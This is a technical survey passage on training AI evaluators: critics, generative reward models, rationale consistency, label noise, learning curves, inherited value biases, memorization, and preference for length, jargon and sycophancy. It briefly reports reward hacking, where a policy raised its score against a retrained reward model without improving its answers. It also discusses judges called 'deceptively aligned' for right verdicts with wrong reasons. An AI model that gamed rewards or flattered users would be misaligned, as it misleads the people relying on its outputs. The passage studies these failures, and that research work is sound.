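Xi and colleagues used two models. The actor answers a mathematics problem, the critic judges whether the answer is right and writes a critique, and the actor revises its answer. Since the problems have known solutions, a program can check both attempts. An obvious way to train the critic is to reward it according to the revised answer, and Xi and colleagues tried three versions with Qwen2.5-3B on school-level word problems:

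- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the original;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

Training with the first two rewards stopped the critic from damaging right answers but did not make it much better at correcting wrong ones. With the third, it corrected more wrong answers but risked spoiling right ones.

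A simple calculation explains both results. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability w, approval leaves it unchanged, and criticism repairs a wrong answer as often as it spoils a right one. Under the first reward, a repair gains 1 and a spoiled answer loses 1, so criticism has a higher expected reward than approval only if w > 1 − w, meaning the answer is more likely wrong than right. The second reward gives the same threshold. It subtracts the original answer's correctness, which the critic cannot affect, so the best critique stays the same. Under the third reward, a spoiled answer loses only 0.2, so criticism has the higher expected reward if w > 0.2 × (1 − w), which is true whenever w is above one sixth.

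Without a critic, the actor got about a third of these problems wrong. A critic that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore score best by approving everything under the first two rewards and criticising everything under the third. Xi and colleagues observed a milder form of this, in which the critic's judgement under each reward improved on either right or wrong answers and worsened on the other kind. In signal detection terms, the rewards shifted the critic's criterion, or how readily it approved answers, without much improving its ability to tell right from wrong.

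Their solution trains the critic in two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns a reward only when it correctly judges the original answer. In Stage II, it earns a reward for a correct revision, plus 0.2 for a correct judgement, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the Stage I model. The table shows results for the 3B model, where judgement accuracy is the share of original answers that the critic correctly classified as right or wrong. MATH contains competition problems and AQuA contains algebra questions.

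| Training of the critic | MATH: right after revision | MATH: judgement accuracy | AQuA: judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 68.2 |
| Both stages, without the judgement reward and drift penalty in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 61.6 |
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 69.9 |

Without any critic, the actor solved 36.9% of the MATH problems, so the full method added almost 12 points. Critics based on the 7B model also raised accuracy on two sets of problems they had not trained on, from 80.3% to 89.7% on one and from 19.4% to 21.4% on the other.

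The improvement in judgement came mainly from the reward for correct judgements. Adding only the revision reward in Stage II raised the number of correct revisions on MATH but left judgement accuracy a point lower than after Stage I. On AQuA, it erased all of the earlier gain in judgement. Writing useful advice and recognising a wrong answer are partly separate skills, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that training a model to write better advice will make it better at recognising wrong answers. Both rewards depended on an answer key, so the experiment shows how to train a critic where answers can be checked. It does not test whether human critiques improve an evaluator.

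When no answer key exists, a better revision is even weaker evidence of a good critique, because the model revising the text might have improved it without help. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by having Qwen3-8B revise the same texts under different conditions and a model score the results out of 100.

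| Feedback given to the writer | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Critique written for a different text | 0.55 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 1.49 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critique from a critic trained for this writer | 2.78 |

Revising without feedback accounts for about a third of the best gain. A critique written for another text helped least. It is the most informative control because it has the same style and detail as the real critique but none of the relevant content.

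The best critic in the table received its reward from a judge given the request, the first version, the critique and the revision. The judge assessed whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the revision still fitted the request. Kim and colleagues trained separate critics for three writer models, then used each critic's feedback to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself produced a gain of 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the Qwen3-4B critic and 2.29 for the Llama-3.2-3B critic. Updating the critic as the writer changed added another 0.76 points.

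A critique's effect on a revision depends on who does the revising. In one comparison, a judge rated critiques from larger critic models more highly, but on average these improved the same writer model's revisions only slightly more than critiques from smaller models did. Larger writer models improved more when given the same critique. A reward based on revisions therefore partly measures the writer's ability. Such a reward is useful for producing better text, but it is an indirect signal for training an evaluator.

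### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

For most open-ended tasks, developers train a generative reward model by rewarding it when its verdict matches a preference label. The reward also reinforces the assessment the model wrote before the verdict, even if that assessment was unsound. Suppose 60% of the model's assessments are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other 40% lead to the right verdict half the time. Then 80% of its verdicts are right, and a quarter of the rewards go to unsound assessments.

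Wang and colleagues devised a measure of the problem, which they call rationale consistency. They took explanations by human experts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. They kept cases with three to seven reasons. The judge under test listed five reasons before its verdict, and another model matched them with the human ones, using each reason at most once. The score is the average over all cases of

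(human reasons that the judge matched) / (human reasons in the list)

In the Tips example, the OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose answer B. o3 checked the length, noticed the missing product name, and matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them, and praised B's emoji and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters without checking their length. The two models were about equally accurate over the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

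The measure is stricter than it looks, because a judge gets no credit for a genuine fault that the expert left out, and one that gives five reasons can match at most 71% of an expert's list of seven. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, but that does not show that the experts' lists were complete. A low score therefore shows that a judge's reasons differ from the expert's, but not that they are wrong.

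Wang and colleagues call a judge deceptively aligned when it gives correct verdicts but wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, and nothing in these experiments points to such aims. A simpler explanation for the wrong reasons is that the reward did not depend on them.

Their training experiment supports this explanation. When they rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Vague references to style or correctness also became more common. In Saunders and colleagues' terms, this kind of training can improve discrimination while making critique worse.

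### Training on the reasons

Wang and colleagues then added a reward for reasons. They multiplied it by the verdict reward, so a judge earned nothing if its verdict was wrong and little if its reasons were poor. This reward is average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit when the reasons that match human ones are near the top of the judge's list. For each match, it takes the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that were matches. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, matches in first and fourth place earn (1/1 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.375, while matches in first and second place earn (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5.

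Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. With the combined reward, rationale consistency reached 37.2% on data similar to the training data. On creative writing it reached 25.3%, only 1.4 points above the untrained model, so most of the improvement in the reasons did not carry over to a new domain. Accuracy did improve on another test, JudgeBench, which uses difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. It rose from 70.0% with verdict-only training to 79.1% for Qwen3-14B, and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

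This method needs a human explanation for every training pair, and most preference data has none. Li and colleagues addressed the shortage with 12,000 pairs that had human critiques and 48,000 that had only labels. They used the critiques to train a model that lists the points a good assessment of a given pair should cover. A second model compares the judge's assessment with this checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

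q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. An assessment that matches two of four checklist points and omits the other two scores 0.67. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, it scores 0.57. The judge earns 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one. When all of its verdicts on a pair are wrong, it revises one of its attempts using the marked checklist, without being told which answer should win.

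The checklist model continues to learn during this process, including from pairs without critiques. It receives a higher reward when its checklists score assessments that reached the right verdict above those that did not. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for verdict-only training. With Gemma3-12B, it was 70.3% versus 67.4%.

Two earlier ways of rewarding reasons did not clearly beat verdict-only training in the same experiment. One, based on rationale consistency, scored 65.9% with Qwen3-4B and 66.6% with Gemma. It nearly matched verdict-only training with a fifth as many pairs, since it could use only the 12,000 that had critiques. The other, which extends a single score for critique quality to pairs without critiques, scored 66.3% and 67.2%.

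Li and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. When they stopped using the checklists on the 48,000 pairs without critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with verdict-only training. When they kept using the checklists but stopped improving the model that wrote them, it fell to 66.7%. Critiques of a fifth of the pairs therefore helped only after the criteria drawn from them had been extended to the remaining pairs, a step that relied on preference labels.

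*RIGHTDIFF* also rewards reasons, but they come from a large Qwen model used as a teacher, not from people. The teacher first listed the differences between two answers and marked each as material or immaterial, with length and decoration normally counting as immaterial. It then wrote criteria from that list without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to support a favourite, and judged the answers by those criteria. Chen and colleagues discarded every example in which the verdict disagreed with the preference label or a quotation did not appear in the answers.

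The judge trained on these examples goes through the same steps in a single text. Its reward is a score for a correct verdict multiplied by a score for how well its reasons match the teacher's. The number of reasons that count is capped at the length of the reference list, and each reason can match only one item. Without the cap, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

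Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on the verdict. Training with each reward started from the same Qwen3-8B judge, which had already learned to imitate the teacher. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
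| Then verdict reward only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Verdict-only training improved the judge's results on RewardBench but worsened them on RM-Bench, where style is a poorer guide to the label. This is what we would expect if the judge had learned to rely more on style. On a separate test built from HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1% but reduced the share of reference reasons the judge found from 68.3% to 54.1%. With the combined reward, accuracy was 77.7% and the judge found 79.6% of the reasons. Another Qwen model wrote the reference reasons, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared style of explanation.

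RM-Bench appears in all three studies and allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Base model | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 3.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 75.1 | 1.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 72.6 | 74.7 | 2.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 71.8 | 76.1 | 4.3 |

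The studies used different data, so their gains cannot be used to rank the methods. All the gains are positive but modest compared with what careful labelling at scale has achieved. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 92.8% on the same benchmark without critiques. The case for critiques is strongest where preference pairs are scarce or expensive.

### Better reasons or just more reasoning

A judge might become more accurate simply by writing more before its verdict. That is unlikely to explain the gains in these comparisons, because the judges trained only on verdicts also wrote reasons first. Li and colleagues found that their judge's assessments were about as long as those of the judges it outperformed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the full method listed 3.3 differences per pair and verdict-only training listed 2.5, but a version that listed 8.1 was less accurate than the full method. Wang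 and colleagues controlled length less well, since they did not limit the number of reasons during training.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques (0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000) while keeping all 60,000 labels the same. Accuracy and the quality of the judge's critiques rose with each increase. This is the most direct evidence that critiques add something that labels do not. But another Qwen model turned the critiques into reference checklists and marked assessments against them, so more critiques also meant more help from that model. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the human critics' contribution from the model's.

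Rewarding reasons also lets a judge learn from more of its attempts. Training reinforces the attempts at a pair that score above their group's average, so a judge rewarded only for its verdict learns nothing when every attempt is right. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a certain pair, all eight attempts in a group will be right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A reward for reasons still separates those attempts, so part of the gain could come from more usable examples. This matters less in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they chose pairs on which the starting model had been right in two to six of eight attempts. A stricter control would reward the judge for matching reasons taken from other pairs, much as Kim and colleagues gave writers critiques of other texts.

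It is harder to establish whether the stated reason led to the verdict. A judge could choose answer B because of its layout and then give a reason that an expert would accept. Multiplying the two rewards does not prevent this, because the judge is rewarded whenever a good reason appears with a right verdict, whether or not one led to the other. Having the judge write its reasons first does not prevent it either, because it has already read both answers and may already have chosen one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some verdicts contradicted the reasons given for them, which shows that the stated reasons do not always determine the verdict.

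Li and colleagues' revision step comes closer to a causal test. It shows the judge which points it missed or got wrong, but not the right verdict, and the judge sometimes changes its verdict. Removing this step lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%. This suggests that better reasons can lead to better verdicts, although some verdicts may have changed simply because the judge tried again.

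A direct test would change whatever the reason refers to. If a judge rejects the first Tips answer for exceeding 100 characters, an experimenter can shorten that answer and change nothing else. The judge's preference for the other answer should then weaken. If that preference stays the same, but disappears when the experimenter removes the other answer's emoji, the judge did not base the verdict on the length limit.

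## How to test whether more feedback removes a failure

Shortening an answer or removing its emoji shows whether an evaluator's verdict depends on length or emoji, but not whether training on more feedback would correct this. To find that out, a developer has to train the evaluator on several amounts of feedback and compare its errors on test cases kept out of training.

A failure is refinable if the error on held-out cases shrinks as the evaluator receives more feedback of the same kind. It is persistent if the error stays, or returns on new cases, however much of that feedback the evaluator receives. The same failure can be persistent under one kind of feedback and refinable under another. For example, an evaluator might still miss wrong drug doses after 100,000 labels from crowd workers, but learn to spot them from 1,000 labels by pharmacists.

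The terms are also relative to the amounts tested, since nobody can supply unlimited feedback. One common description of a learning curve is

e(n) = e∞ + a × n^(−b)

e(n) is the error rate after n pairs, and a and b determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. e∞ is the floor that the error rate cannot fall below, however much of this feedback is added. For a persistent failure, e∞ is above zero. The table compares two invented curves, with n counted in units of 10,000 pairs.

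| Training pairs | Error without a floor: 40 × n^(−0.2) | Error with a floor of 15%: 15 + 25 × n^(−0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 30,000 | 32.1% | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1 million | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| 10 million | 10.0% | 16.6% |

The curves stay within about one percentage point of each other up to 100,000 pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, an error rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so an experiment of that size could not show which failure has a floor. The experimenter would also have to count errors on both good and bad answers, to avoid mistaking added strictness for better judgement.

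### Four causes and the curves they predict

A curve is easier to interpret alongside an intervention, in which the developer changes one thing and keeps the amount of feedback the same.

| Cause of the failure | Error on held-out cases as similar pairs are added | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few correct labels on the relevant cases | Keeps falling, but slowly if those cases are rare | A larger share of pairs about those cases |
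| Labels that are wrong in the same direction | Falls, then levels off | Corrected labels on the same pairs |
| Knowledge that the evaluator lacks | Stays high from the start | The missing facts, or a more knowledgeable base model |
| Raters who share no standard | Levels off at the rate of disagreement | A stated criterion, or information about whose judgement to predict |

When correct labels are scarce, the total number of pairs can be misleading. If only 1% of pairs bear on a failure, 100,000 pairs contain 1,000 useful ones. Replacing 9,000 of the others with relevant pairs would multiply the useful ones by ten without enlarging the data set. The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* similarly reweights existing pairs and collects no new ones. This raised Hard accuracy, which suggests that some of the original error came from the balance of the data, not its quantity.

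Random labelling errors have much the same effect as having fewer labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones and reports benchmark accuracies of 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. A random label is right about half the time, so most labels were still correct even when three quarters were random. By the earlier calculation for flipped labels, a developer in that case would need about 16 times as many labels to detect a narrow majority with the same certainty.

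When labels are wrong in the same direction, adding more makes a model learn the error more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a small shift, from 50% to 53%, in how often raters choose one of two answers. This shift would rarely be detectable in 100 labels, but with about 1,100 it is two standard errors from an even split. If most labels are wrong on a tenth of all cases, a reward model that learns its labels perfectly will have a 10% error rate. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that public preference pairs helped only after they were checked.

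Some one-directional errors do less damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in how strongly raters stated their preferences barely affected accuracy, which depends only on which answer wins. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the damage also varied by type of error when an imperfect automatic checker was used to train policies rather than reward models. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting certain formats had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid those formats. But when the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, training levelled off below its best result, and some other patterns of false acceptance made training collapse.

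The developer also needs test labels that do not share the raters' error. If the same people label the training and test pairs, an evaluator that copies their mistakes will appear to improve steadily.

When a model lacks the knowledge needed to judge an answer, its performance stays flat as feedback increases. Suppose two answers give different boiling points for a rare solvent that the base model has never encountered. Labels on other chemistry questions will not help it choose. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of three sizes on up to 15 million pairs built from votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and measured their loss on six tests with checkable answers. As the training data grew, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of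 the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently.

All three sizes learned from the same votes, so the difference came from the base models. That difference may have been in knowledge, but larger models also reason better. A cleaner test would give the small model the relevant facts along with the prompt.

When raters share no standard, an evaluator's error rate can't fall below the rate at which they disagree, because even an evaluator that always sides with the majority contradicts the minority's labels. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, on creative and everyday requests that need no technical accuracy. Voters named a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons, but the analysis found no unified preference behind their choices. On tests of subjective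 preference, Wang and colleagues found that the loss of their StackExchange models levelled off early or even rose, whatever the model's size. They suspect that raters' standards conflict, for example because some readers want brevity and others want detail. After they corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still brought no improvement.

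The curve can level off because raters share an error or because they lack a shared standard, and repeated labelling would help to tell which. Raters who share an error agree with one another but not with an expert who has checked the facts. When there is no shared standard, raters disagree with one another, although each may give the same answer again a month later. If raters contradict their own earlier labels, the cause is more likely to be carelessness or a very close call.

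### Values inherited from the base model

An evaluator begins preference training with tendencies that its base model acquired from pretraining text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much preference data it takes to remove one of them. They first compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

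To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Ten leading reward models scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which would not have happened if the models simply scored certain words higher whatever the prompt.

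The Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

The same difference was present in the base models. Christian and colleagues compared the probability p that Gemma gives a word with the probability q that Llama gives it, using the score

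½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is to use the word. The weight ½ (p + q) keeps the list from being dominated by words that neither model would ever use. Of about 85,500 words and word fragments, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models compared.

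They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. One data set, from Skywork, contained about 77,000 pairs. They drew four others, of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs, from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. During the Skywork run, they saved the models every 1,000 steps and had each saved version score the words.

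The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. Over that period, the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered them for "accuracy".

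In the final models, more preference data reduced the gap between these two base models. Christian and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to mitigate it. It made little difference which collection the pairs came from.

The gap stopped narrowing within a run, yet it was smaller in models trained on more data. Each step used 16 pairs and training went through the data twice, so the gap levelled off after about 50,000 pairs, before the first pass had ended. But by step 4,000 the ranking of the whole vocabulary had nearly settled. Two randomly chosen words were already in their final order about seven times in eight for the Llama model, and more than nine times in ten for the Gemma model. A plateau within a run may therefore mark the end of learning in that run rather than a limit on what a model can learn from the pairs, so it is better to compare models trained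 separately on different amounts of data.

By that test, more feedback mostly removes the failure for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Christian and colleagues trained a third reward model on Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap with the Llama model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and may have widened. The gap was still there after 106,000 pairs, the largest number tested.

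A gap also remained between two publicly available reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, after training on more than 630,000 comparison pairs. Their developers had used a different method, which keeps the base model's language output and adds a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suggest that the regulariser may also preserve the base model's values, and say that finding out would take more targeted experiments. Because both the method and the amount of data changed, this result does not show that the gap would remain after 630,000 comparisons with the ordinary method.

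Christian and colleagues name further limits. They followed only two dimensions of value, and correcting many at once might take more data. Their own reward models were small, and requiring one-word answers restricts the prompts the method can use. The question of what the greatest thing is also has no correct answer. The gap between the two evaluators measures the influence of the base model, so it could close even if both share a bias from the labels.

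Scarcity is a plausible explanation for the gaps that remained, because few ordinary preference pairs contrast love with freedom. As an illustration, suppose that the base model's initial leaning is worth as much as 1,000 relevant labels, and that a share s of the training pairs is relevant. After n pairs, the part of the leaning that remains is

1,000 / (1,000 + s × n)

If 1% of the pairs are relevant, 88% of the leaning remains after 13,000 pairs, 49% after 106,000 and 14% after 630,000. With 10,000 pairs that all contrast agency and communion, only 9% would remain. Christian and colleagues did not train on such targeted pairs. Training Qwen on them would show whether its gap is hard to correct or whether ordinary preference data rarely addresses it.

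### Memorised pairs

A reward model can also fit its training labels without learning anything that carries over to new pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with a method called counterfactual memorization. For each preference pair, they compared two averages:

memorization = (probability of the right label when the pair was in the training data) − (probability of the right label when it was not)

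To obtain both averages, they trained the same reward model once on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. The invented pairs below show what the measure captures and what it misses.

| Invented pair | In the training data | Not in the training data | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule that the model has learned | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
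| Is an exception that the model has memorised | 95% | 35% | 60 points |
| Remains unlearned | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

Because a low score can mean success or failure on both sides, Verhoeven and colleagues also examined the two averages separately.

They used two collections in which people had compared answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment that they used has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users, with all answers from a single Llama model. They put either all of a user's pairs into a subset or none, so that a reward model couldn't learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest.

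The base model, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained on the pairs three times because the aim was to study memorization. Accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass and then dropped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment, so repeating the same feedback is not a substitute for collecting more.

In both collections, the strength of the raters' preference was one of the best predictors of memorization. Reward models gave high probabilities to the right label on strongly preferred pairs they had trained on, but on new pairs, a stronger preference hardly improved their predictions except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization, because an ideal model would learn general rules for obvious cases and memorize only subtle or controversial ones.

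This is compatible with the Bradley-Terry loss giving the most weight to pairs that the model has not yet ranked correctly, because a heavy weight does not guarantee that the model learns anything from a pair. Close calls may push the model in opposite directions and partly cancel out. In PRISM, the loss also included the strength of the rater's preference, which may have contributed to the result. That cannot explain the similar finding on Community Alignment, where Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the strength afterwards from prompts that several users had answered.

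The reward models also memorised accidental patterns in how the data had been collected. In PRISM, they learned to favour the style of particular language models whose answers people tended to prefer. When one of these language models lost a comparison, the reward models predicted people's choice fairly well if they had trained on that pair of answers, but much less well if the pair was new. In Community Alignment, they did badly on new pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The reward models were never given anyone's education level, so they must have picked up on something in the prompts and choices.

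Length and compliance showed a similar pattern. The reward models generalised well to new pairs in which the longer answer won or the preferred answer did what the user asked, but they had to memorise many of the pairs in which a brief answer or a refusal won.

High accuracy on the training pairs can conceal a failure. Suppose the longer answer wins in 600 of 1,000 training pairs. A reward model could learn to score longer answers higher and memorise the 400 exceptions, which would give it 100% accuracy on the training pairs and 60% on new ones. If the developer doubles the data and the proportions stay the same, the model can memorise 800 exceptions, and neither figure changes.

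Ordinary held-out pairs can hide some of the failure too. If the same 21 language models wrote both the training and test answers, a reward model gets credit for recognising their styles. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend keeping whole groups of users or whole answering models out of training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) also shows that familiar data can mislead. In the situations used for reward learning, a reward function learned from partly mislabelled comparisons was closer to the true reward than one learned from correct labels, but it was further from the true reward in the situations that arose during later reinforcement learning. When some labels were wrong, adding more preference data also seemed to make matters worse.

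In the memorization estimates, the figure for new pairs is noisy because it averages only five training runs. The features that Verhoeven and colleagues examined explained only 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment, and these associations have not been shown to be causal. A smaller check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, with slightly more memorization and little improvement on new pairs.

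### Flat curves at one scale

Neither experiment can show that a failure persists in general. Christian and colleagues trained small models on at most 106,000 pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues did not vary the amount of feedback, because each of their subsets contained about four fifths of the data. They could identify errors that good training results conceal, but they could not tell whether ten times as many pairs would remove those errors.

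The StackExchange experiment gives some evidence that more pairs can help. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure stayed roughly stable, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. At that rate, going from 10,000 pairs to 20,000 helps as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, so someone running a short experiment could easily mistake slow progress for a permanent limit.

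Progress can also be sudden. In the run with the 72-billion-parameter model, the training loss dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, so an experiment that ended at 10 million would have missed the drop. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences.

A larger model may not reduce every failure. In Christian and colleagues' comparison of base models, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with model size. If reward models inherit that wider gap, a larger base model would need more preference data to close it.

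If more labels do not remove a failure, a different method may. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) divides reward-model failures by whether a linear adjustment to a trained model's internal representation can remove them. The adjustment reduced the simpler biases, which had survived ordinary preference training, with very little labelled data and without making the scores worse overall.

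The opposite mistake is to conclude that more feedback can remove a failure because the failure has disappeared from the test set. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on pairs that targeted its known faults. A policy trained against the retrained model still found ways to raise its score without giving better answers, and most of these ways were new.

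## Preference for length, polish and flattery

A reward model can come to favour bulleted lists even if every label it trains on is correct. Suppose that one answer in each training pair contains a list, and that this is the better answer in 80% of pairs. Suppose also that the reward model can pick the better answer from its content alone 70% of the time, and that the two clues err independently. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then gives each clue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

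list: ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

content: ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

When the list and the content point to different answers, the list has more weight, so the answer with the list always wins. A model that judges content correctly 90% of the time gives content a weight of 2.20, and its verdict then always follows the content.

| Test pairs | Better answer has the list | Accuracy with 70% content reading | Accuracy with 90% content reading |
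|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training pairs | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Lists unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Lists mostly in worse answers | 20% | 20% | 90% |

More pairs of the same kind would only make the weights more precise. A developer can instead improve the model's reading or change the mix of pairs. Out of 1,000 training pairs, 800 have the list in the better answer and 200 have it in the worse one. Adding 600 constructed pairs with the list in the worse answer reduces the list's weight to ln(800/800), which is zero. Adding 1,400 reduces it to ln(800/1,600), or about −0.69, so the reward model gives an answer a lower score for containing a list.

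### Retraining on constructed pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried this second remedy on existing reward models. They studied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily).

For each feature they built 100 counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, and not with the original, keeps any side effects of rewriting on both sides. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Two measures compare the evaluator with these votes:

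skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator and the human majority choose differently

An evaluator can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If people prefer the longer version in three pairs out of ten and the evaluator prefers it in three different pairs, the skews match, but the two disagree on six pairs, so miscalibration is 60%.

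Four reward models trained on the older Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose lists about as often. Average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%.

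The jargon result resembles the invented example. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was labelled as better 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon often accompanies expertise. When jargon was added to an otherwise similar answer, most people disliked it, but the reward models were almost neutral. When only one answer contained a list, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time.

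To retrain the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Using 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature produced the following changes, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
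|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

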